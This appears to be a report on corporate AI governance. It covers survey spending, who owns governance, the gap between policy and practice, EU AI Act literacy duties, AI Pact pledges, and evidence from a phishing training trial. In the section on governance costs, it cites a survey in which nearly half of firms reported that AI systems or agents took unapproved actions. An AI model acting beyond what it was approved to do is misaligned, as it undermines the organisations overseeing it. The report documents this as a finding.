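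The survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey found larger sums than the IAPP's. Among companies with less than $1 billion in revenue, 40 percent expected to spend under $1 million on responsible AI and another 40 percent expected to spend $1 million to $5 million. The Stanford survey was more recent and counted technical systems and legal services, which may explain much of the difference. The largest companies planned to spend far more in dollars, but not necessarily as a share of revenue. For example, a company with $30 billion in revenue and a $50 million budget would spend 0.17 percent of its revenue, while one with $500 million in revenue and a $1 million budget would spend 0.2 percent.

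Surveys disagree about how many companies lack a policy. The share was 11 percent in the Stanford HAI and McKinsey survey, but Bacudo (2026), in *Businesses boost AI spending as governance lags behind*, reports a survey of 185 business transformation leaders in which only 46 percent of organizations had an AI governance policy and 27 percent had neither a policy nor plans for one. Some of the fall over time in the share without policies may also be due to a different sample. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) drew on about 500 organizations, while the previous round, described in McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, had more than 750 respondents.

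Companies most often give responsibility for AI governance to an existing department. In the IAPP's survey, privacy teams led this work at 22 percent of organizations, legal and compliance teams at another 22 percent, IT at 17 percent and security at 5 percent. Information security came first in Stanford HAI's figures, but that category also includes fraud and privacy, so the two results are closer than they look. The share of companies that gave the main responsibility to a dedicated AI governance role rose from 14 to 17 percent in a year. The AI Index's highlights mistakenly describe this as 17 percent growth in such roles, although the survey counted companies, not jobs.

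More companies are also making an executive accountable for AI. ITPro's *UK firms sharpen AI governance focus* reports a KPMG survey in which 64 percent of British firms made senior executives accountable for AI decisions, compared with 54 percent of firms elsewhere. Companies that assign responsibility clearly also tend to have better practices. On McKinsey's four-level scale, organizations that gave responsibility to a dedicated AI role or to their audit and ethics staff averaged 2.6, while those with no clearly accountable department averaged 1.8. However, a company organized enough to assign responsibility would probably score well on much of the scale anyway.

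In both large surveys, lack of knowledge was a more common obstacle than lack of money. Stanford HAI found that 59 percent of companies saw gaps in knowledge and training as a main obstacle, 48 percent cited budgets or other resources, and 14 percent cited weak executive support. In the IAPP's survey, 49 percent cited a poor understanding of AI, 32 percent budgets, and 10 percent a lack of board support. These obstacles overlap, because a company with a bigger budget could hire people who already have the knowledge.

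Privacy teams have often taken on AI governance while losing staff. Cisco (2026) surveyed more than 5,200 professionals with privacy duties and concluded that their organizations were taking on AI governance without being fully prepared. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security specialists, found in its latest survey that the median privacy team had shrunk from eight people to five, and that half of the respondents expected their budgets to fall within a year. Reviewing 100 AI systems might take most of such a team's working hours.

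Almost all of these organizations sell AI governance training, advice or software, and most would benefit if readers concluded that companies should spend more.

| Survey | Respondents | Date | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPP and Credo AI | 671 people in 45 countries and territories | Spring 2024 | Certification and training (IAPP), governance tools (Credo AI) |
| Stanford HAI and McKinsey | About 500 organizations, none in China | December 2025 to January 2026 | Consulting (McKinsey) |
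| ISACA | More than 1,800 privacy professionals | Published January 2026 | Certification and training |
| OneTrust | Unknown number | Published September 2026 | Governance tools |
| KPMG | Unknown number of senior business leaders | Published September 2026 | Auditing and consulting |
| Business Transformation World Summit | 185 transformation leaders | Published October 2026 | Conference places |
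| DNSFilter | Unknown number of IT professionals | Published November 2026 | Network filtering |

### A title without authority

A company can make someone responsible for AI without giving that person control over it. ITPro's *UK tech leaders are implementing AI faster than related governance* describes an IBM survey of 1,667 senior AI leaders, including 100 in the UK. Only 16 percent of the British chief AI officers said they had full authority over AI investment. A governance manager several levels below them probably has even less power to stop a project.

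*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) describes this problem best. It draws on interviews with 25 people, out of more than 150 contacted. Most of the 25 worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Colleagues were usually friendly and willing to help. But the ethics staff lacked authority and resources, so they had to persuade each product team to act.

They faced three obstacles. Companies organized their work around launches, so fixes that might delay a launch could go undone. Managers rewarded measurable results, and prevented harms are hard to measure. Frequent reorganizations broke up the working relationships that gave these people almost all their influence. Some, especially those from marginalized groups, took serious personal risks by raising problems.

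The study uses the sociological term "decoupling" for a gap between formal policy and what people do or achieve. Employees may ignore the policy, or they may follow it without achieving the intended result. The second kind of decoupling is more likely when results are hard to measure, as they usually are in AI ethics.

A shortage of staff can cause this second kind of gap. Suppose the company with 100 systems has one reviewer instead of the 3.6 it needs. The reviewer has 1,700 hours for 6,200 hours of work, so if they shorten every review by the same proportion, a 30-hour review takes about 8 hours. The company can truthfully report that it reviewed every system on schedule, but the reviewer may have had time only to read the supplier's documents, not to test whether they were accurate.

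The interviews seem to contradict the surveys, in which few people blamed executives or the board. The interviewees worked at technology companies with at least 6,000 employees, where the pressure to launch products may be greater than at an insurer or a retailer. Leaders' support may also have improved since 2022. The surveys may not show this, however, because an executive can sincerely support a program without giving it staff or the power to refuse a launch, and a question about "support" doesn't separate the two.

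Later research suggests that responsible-AI work has become more official but not much easier. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) notes that companies now formally assign this work to many employees who never volunteered, while earlier efforts often relied on enthusiasts. Its review of past studies still finds resistance from leaders and pressure to work fast. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) compares the work to corporate privacy work, where earlier research found that procedures often achieved superficial compliance without protecting consumers.

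*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people doing this work, published from 2019 to August 2025. It found greater awareness, more routine procedures and wider use of toolkits, but continuing shortages of training, expertise and organizational support. Several of the reviewers work at Microsoft, which has an interest in how people see the industry, though their conclusions are not flattering to it. About four-fifths of the studies included participants from the United States and only nine included participants from Asia, so the findings may not apply everywhere.

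A Stanford HAI policy brief (2023) on the 2023 interviews argues that government regulation could give leaders a stronger reason to prioritize ethics. Regulation would help most if it required companies to give reviewers enough time and the power to stop a system. A rule that required only a written policy could produce more decoupling.

### Does governance pay for itself?

McKinsey argues that responsible-AI spending is "not a tax on innovation". In its survey, organizations that invested $25 million or more in responsible AI were far more likely to report that AI had affected their operating earnings by over 5 percent. In *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025*, Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde (2025) similarly suggest that good governance may speed up innovation. This is possible, since a company that knows its systems work can use them more widely. But McKinsey's comparison provides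 little evidence that the spending caused the effect on earnings.

Company size could produce the same pattern. Very few companies with under $1 billion in revenue expected to spend $25 million, while 41 percent of those with at least $30 billion did. In a hypothetical group of 100 large and 100 small companies, 60 percent of the large ones and 20 percent of the small ones profit from AI. Fifty of the large companies and five of the small ones spend heavily on governance, which has no effect on profit. About 56 percent of the heavy spenders would still profit from AI, compared with 34 percent of the rest.

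Success with AI can also lead companies to invest in security. KPMG found that 71 percent of firms with established returns from AI included cybersecurity and data security among their AI budget priorities, compared with 36 percent of firms still experimenting. Firms with established returns have working systems to protect and the money to protect them. Gartner found in a survey of 360 organizations that those with AI governance platforms were 3.4 times as likely to be highly effective at AI governance, but companies that already govern AI well may be more likely to buy a platform.

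Controlled experiments could separate these explanations, but only two of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed used them. A company could introduce a new review process in a randomly chosen half of its departments and compare their incidents, delays and project results with those of the other half. The comparison would need many departments, or several years, because serious incidents are rare.

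Suppose the company with 100 systems had an 8 percent chance of an AI incident each year, matching the share of organizations that reported one to Stanford HAI, and its $620,000 program prevented every incident. The program would break even through prevention alone only if a year with incidents would otherwise cost at least $7.75 million. With risk tiers and automation, that threshold would be $3 million, not counting the price of the software.

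The result depends on what counts as an incident. Nearly half of OneTrust's respondents reported that AI systems or agents had taken unapproved actions in the past year. With a 50 percent chance of a bad year, the $620,000 program would need to prevent only $1.24 million in losses in such a year to break even. But many unapproved actions probably cost very little, and no program prevents all of them.

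Gartner projects that effective governance technology could cut regulatory expenses by 20 percent. If that applied to the $620,000, it would save $124,000 a year, so a tool bought only for this purpose would have to cost less than that each year.

Governance can also delay AI projects. In OneTrust's survey, 96 percent of respondents said that governance, risk or review requirements had slowed, paused or complicated at least one AI project, and 77 percent of the British leaders in IBM's survey said such processes slowed them down. Stanford HAI's results were more evenly split, with 19 percent of companies reporting that their responsible-AI policies got products to market faster and 16 percent reporting the opposite. Some delays are worthwhile, such as the weeks an employer spends fixing a hiring tool that would have treated applicants unfairly.

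Even an accurate calculation of this kind would leave out harm to people outside the company. An applicant whom the tool wrongly rejects loses a job, while the employer may hire someone else and never learn of the mistake.

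## Staff training

Companies that use AI cite gaps in knowledge as an obstacle more often than gaps in budget, which is a reason to train staff. European law also requires companies to support training, though the requirement is loosely worded. But large trials of security training, which employers have run for much longer than AI training, found small effects on what people do, and the evidence on AI training is more limited.

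### Who needs to learn what

Velasco, Pal and Schneider (2026), in *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, propose sorting people by how much they work with AI and how serious the consequences are, not by seniority or technical background. In their proposal, everyone needs some AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI with an understanding of its risks. People who use particular systems in their jobs need more, and those who oversee high-risk systems need the most. The proposal has no further level for people who build, test or audit AI systems, but they need training of their own.

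The law sets no number of hours, so the lengths in this table are rough estimates.

| Training | Who needs it | Content | Realistic length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic literacy | Everyone, including contractors | Which tools the company allows, what data to keep out of them, why output can be false or biased | 30 minutes to 2 hours, plus a short update when the tools change |
| Role training | People who approve AI systems or oversee their decisions | How a particular system fails, how to check its output, when to override it or switch it off | 1 to 2 days with real cases, repeated yearly or when the system changes |
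| Specialist training | Testers, engineers and auditors | Designing tests for errors and bias, attacking a system to find weaknesses, judging evidence | 3 weeks or more of courses, then months of supervised work |

If an employer uses software to rank job applicants, a basic course can teach recruiters not to paste applications into a public chatbot, but it won't teach them to notice when the software starts ranking older applicants lower. To teach that, a trainer could give the person overseeing the software 40 past applications, 10 of them badly ranked, and afterwards point out the ones they missed. Comparing how many they find before and after the training directly measures whether it worked. A specialist would learn to design that exercise and to check whether the bad rankings have a common cause.

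Velasco and colleagues argue that most corporate AI training aims at productivity. Employees learn how to get good output from a tool, but not how to recognize misleading output or what the law requires of them. An employer could therefore truthfully report a large AI training budget while spending almost none of it on safety.

### What EU law requires in December 2026

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has required AI literacy since February 2, 2025. The original version required companies that supply or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others operating the systems for them, but the Act did not define "sufficient".

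The European Commission later proposed removing this duty from companies and giving the task to itself and the member states, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, kept the duty but weakened it. Under the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but don't have to guarantee any specific level for any individual. The law's stated reason is that a strict duty did not suit every kind of company and burdened smaller ones in particular. The change took effect on July 27, 2026, three days after publication, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

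The difference is smaller than it looks, because "to their best extent" already gave some protection to a company that tried and fell short. But while an authority could previously argue that employees knew too little, it would now have to argue that the company took no measures, or took measures that didn't suit its staff and systems.

The duty still covers ordinary uses of AI. OKDIARIO's *ChatGPT entra en el foco de la normativa europea* relays an example from the Commission in which employees use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate texts. Their employer has to tell them about specific risks, such as the model generating false information. The duty also covers contractors. In an example from Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence And Human Resources In The EU*, an outside call center runs a company's AI tool for sorting calls, and the call center's staff need to know how to use the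 tool and what can go wrong.

Companies don't need a certificate or a dedicated AI officer to meet the AI literacy duty, and they can keep their own records of training and guidance. Before the amendment, the European Commission's *AI Literacy Questions and Answers* warned that asking staff to read a system's instructions might be "ineffective and insufficient". National authorities have supervised the duty since early August 2026 and can impose penalties under national rules, taking into account how serious and deliberate a failure was.

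For high-risk systems, the Act also requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Velasco and colleagues write that this duty remains in force. The Act still contains it, but the amendments postponed the date from which it applies.

| Duty | Applies from | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ensure sufficient AI literacy (original wording) | February 2, 2025 | Replaced |
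| Support the development of AI literacy | July 27, 2026 | In force |
| Competent overseers for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software | December 2, 2027, postponed from August 2, 2026 | Not yet applicable |
| Competent overseers for high-risk AI in products under EU safety law | August 2, 2028 | Not yet applicable |

The employer with the ranking software must therefore already support its recruiters' AI literacy, but the Act's specific rule on competent overseers won't apply to it for another year. This order is odd because the overseer's competence matters much more to a rejected applicant than the rest of the staff's general knowledge.

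### What companies promised under the AI Pact

The European Commission set up the AI Pact to get companies to prepare before the AI Act's deadlines. Euronews (2024) reported that OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon were among the first to sign its voluntary pledges in September 2024, while Meta had not signed. The Commission asked each signatory for at least three commitments: to adopt an AI governance strategy, to identify systems likely to count as high risk, and to promote AI awareness and literacy among staff. The literacy pledge did not specify hours of training, the share of staff to be trained or a test.

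The European Commission's *AI Pact pledgers' achievements* reports that more than 230 organizations have made pledges and that all of them have "initiated internal processes" to meet the three commitments. This is a very low standard, since a company could meet it by putting training on a meeting agenda.

In April 2025, two months after the AI literacy duty began to apply, the EU AI Office's *Living Repository of AI Literacy Practices* (2025) listed 28 programs that signatories had described in detail. Fourteen companies had fully introduced their programs, 13 had partly introduced them, and one was still planning. These companies had volunteered as examples, so signatories in general were probably further behind. By November 2025, the collection had grown to more than 40 examples, including some from the public sector, according to European Digital Innovation Hubs (2025).

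The first eight companies on the list of fully introduced programs mostly measure attendance, satisfaction or careers:

- Booking.com counts how many people in its legal and public affairs teams watch or listen to the training and how many join an internal discussion group.
- The insurer Generali tracks course completion, ratings and skills, and reports that about 40 percent of participants saw their role evolve afterwards.
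- Criteo, an advertising company, has trained more than 130 people in 17 sessions. It began in 2016, so neither the AI Act nor the pact can be the reason.
- Asimov AI, which has at most 15 employees, trains customers during the calls that introduce its software. Its chief executive later phones them to ask whether they understand AI better.

The energy company EnBW reports a marked improvement on standardized tests but gives no scores. Fastweb, an Italian telecommunications company, comes closest to describing a result. It trained contacts in its departments to assess AI risks. It assessed more than 90 uses of AI and blocked one prohibited use as a result. None of the eight discloses how often employees made mistakes with AI before and after training.

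The European Commission's *Living repository to foster learning and exchange on AI literacy* (2025) states that publishing these programs doesn't mean the Commission has endorsed or evaluated them, and that a company can't assume that copying one makes it compliant with Article 4.

### How many employees have had training

In a 2025 World Economic Forum survey cited by Velasco and colleagues, 77 percent of companies planned to retrain staff or improve their skills for working with AI. Nearly a quarter of European workers already use AI for work tasks, according to a Commission survey, and so need some training. These surveys measured plans and use, so they don't show how many employees have taken a course.

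Even a question about completed training would produce different answers from employers and workers. Suppose eight of ten equally large companies run AI courses, and each course reaches a quarter of the staff. Accurate answers would then show 80 percent of employers providing training but only 20 percent of workers having received it. Workers may also forget a short video that their employer counted as a course.

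Training records can settle such disagreements because they show how much training employees complete, which a survey asking only whether an organization trains its staff would miss. UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system, requires all full-time employees to take security training every year. During a trial in 2023, an average of 83.7 percent were up to date with it. Employees who clicked on a fake phishing email, a message that imitates an attempt to steal passwords or install harmful software, also got a short lesson, but they finished only 24 percent of those lessons.

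### The phishing trial at UC San Diego Health

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month trial with 19,789 employees of a hospital system. The hospital system randomly divided them into five groups and sent each person one fake phishing email a month. Anyone in the control group who clicked on the link saw an ordinary error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw a lesson, either as a static page or an interactive exercise, and either on phishing in general or on the email they had just fallen for.

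On average, the trained groups' click rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's, which was about 13.8 percent across the ten emails. In a company of 10,000 people, training would therefore reduce the number who clicked on a typical email from about 1,380 to 1,210, and an attacker may need only one person to click. The choice of email mattered far more than training, since fewer than 2 percent of people clicked on a message about an Outlook password and almost 31 percent clicked on one about vacation policy.

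The annual course had no measurable benefit. People who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as people who were overdue. This comparison wasn't randomized, but Ho and colleagues adjusted for the email, the month and each person's earlier clicks.

The effect was small partly because only people who clicked saw a lesson. The share of employees who had clicked at least once rose from about 10 percent after one month to 56 percent after eight. If a quarter of the people in the trained groups had seen a lesson by the time of an average email, the lesson would have had to reduce their click rate by almost 7 points to produce the overall difference of 1.7 points. That would be a respectable effect on those people, but the overall difference is the right measure for an employer, who pays for the whole program.

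Most employees also ignored the lessons, and more than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds. People who finished an interactive lesson were 19 percent less likely to click later than people who received one but didn't finish it. Ho and colleagues see this as some evidence of learning, because finishing a static lesson was not linked to fewer clicks. However, finishing an interactive lesson required answering every question, so the people who finished may have been more careful to begin with.

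Two earlier studies fit this result. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), 801 people in the group offered voluntary training clicked on two or more fake emails, compared with 647 in the group without it. Lain and Jost found in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) that training worked mainly as a regular reminder of the threat, and that employees rarely read the content. They concluded that employees fall for phishing more from inattention than from lack of knowledge. If so, a monthly reminder would provide most of the benefit at very little cost.

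Some evidence does favor training. Ho and colleagues cite a study of 7,089 Korean organizations in which those that spent more time on security training had fewer incidents. But organizations that take training seriously probably also have better software and more security staff. Laboratory studies have also found much larger benefits, though their volunteers had agreed to spend time on the lessons.

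### Does AI training reduce mistakes?

Velasco and colleagues found no published evidence that any AI literacy program achieves what Article 4 calls for. The missing evidence would include any showing that training stops employees from leaking confidential data to chatbots. They also cite a 2024 review that found that the validated AI literacy tests were designed for students and the general public. An employer that wants to test its staff would have to adapt one or write its own. Velasco and colleagues therefore advise against introducing certificates yet.

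A course can raise people's overall test scores without improving the skill their employer most needs. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), a controlled experiment on a related question, tested an exercise in which people played the part of a language model. Their overall literacy score was 55.2, compared with 51.4 in the control group. They scored higher on understanding AI and working with data, but not significantly higher on recognizing when AI was trying to persuade them (5.53 against 5.42).

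Over-reliance, or following AI advice when it is wrong, is harder to reduce. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When an AI system showed them an incorrect label, the tutors were wrong 66 percent of the time and the members of the public 75.5 percent. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but if professional experience reduces errors by only about 10 percentage points, a two-hour general course on AI is unlikely to reduce them much more.

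Changing what people see while they use an AI system may help more than training them beforehand. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists experiments with disclaimers, highlighted text and descriptions of the tasks that an AI system tends to get wrong, as well as one with training in writing prompts. But the results of such experiments are easy to misread. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received AI advice that was right 75 percent of the time, so someone who always followed it would have been right 75 percent of the time without catching any errors. With a more detailed display, the share of cases in which people correctly followed or overruled the advice rose from 61.8 to 66.9 percent. It rose because they had become more willing to follow the advice, not because they were better at spotting its errors.

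A company that tests its staff training should count how often staff accept wrong output separately from how often they reject correct output. With a recruitment tool, accepting wrong output might mean turning away a good applicant because the software ranked them low.

### How far the phishing results carry over

The phishing results probably apply quite well to yearly AI courses for the whole staff, because in both cases employees have to remember what they learned months earlier while trying to finish another task. Ho and colleagues cite research in which people's scores on security quizzes fell back to their old level within four or five months, and in one study within a month.

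They apply less well to simple facts employees don't yet know. Most office workers have heard of phishing, but many may not know which chatbot their company has approved or whether it keeps what they type. Telling them once could change what they do, and a notice inside the tool could remind them.

Role training differs even more from the phishing lessons. For someone who oversees a high-risk system, checking its output is the job, and a good course gives them repeated practice with feedback. AI errors also don't usually come from an attacker who chooses the most convincing message. But an overseer who sees hundreds of correct answers in a row may stop looking closely, so inattention could still be the main problem. The phishing trials don't show how well a two-day course would prevent this.

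### What $1.2 million buys

Training 10,000 employees for two hours each takes 20,000 hours, the equivalent of almost 12 people working full time for a year. At $60 an hour, that working time costs $1.2 million before any course fee. The same amount would pay for seven governance specialists for a year, at the roughly $100 an hour that governance staff earn.

A company could also divide the sum by role:

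| Use | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short briefing for everyone | 10,000 people × 0.5 hours × $60 | $300,000 |
| Role training for people who approve or oversee AI | 200 people × 16 hours × $60 | $192,000 |
| Specialist courses | 10 people × 120 hours × $100 | $120,000 |
| Left for technical limits | | $588,000 |

Technical limits do not depend on employees remembering their training. For example, a company can block unapproved chatbots on its network, or install a filter that stops employees from pasting customer records into a chatbot.

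Suppose employees would otherwise paste confidential data into chatbots 1,000 times a year. If two hours of training prevented a tenth of these leaks, close to the relative effect in the phishing trial, preventing each leak would cost $12,000. If the remaining $588,000 paid for a filter that stopped 80 percent of the leaks, preventing each would cost $735. These numbers are invented, and a real filter would miss personal phones and sometimes block legitimate work. But on these assumptions, even a filter that stopped 5 percent of the leaks would cost slightly less per prevented leak than the training.

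Email gives a more realistic comparison. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) reports that UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month and that its filter blocks half of them. If the filter caught 99.9 percent of the bad messages, about 15,000 would still get through. Catching 99.95 percent would halve that number, while the training in the trial reduced clicks by about an eighth. However, improving a filter that is already so accurate may be expensive, and HealthTech's publisher, CDW, sells technology.

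Spending on role training and specialists is harder to replace with technical limits, because no filter can judge whether an applicant deserved a low ranking. A company in the EU also can't rely on technical limits alone, because blocking a website doesn't develop employees' AI literacy. A half-hour briefing could be enough for employees who use AI only occasionally, if it covers the tools they have and the risks of using them.

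Two hours of training for each employee at a 20-person company would cost only $2,400. European lawmakers were worried about the burden on small companies, which therefore probably comes less from staff time than from working out what to teach.

A large company could test its training course as it would test a new review process, by training a random half of its departments first and comparing how often its filter stops a leak in each half. It could also add known errors to the AI output that employees check, in exercises that don't affect real decisions, and count how many each half catches.
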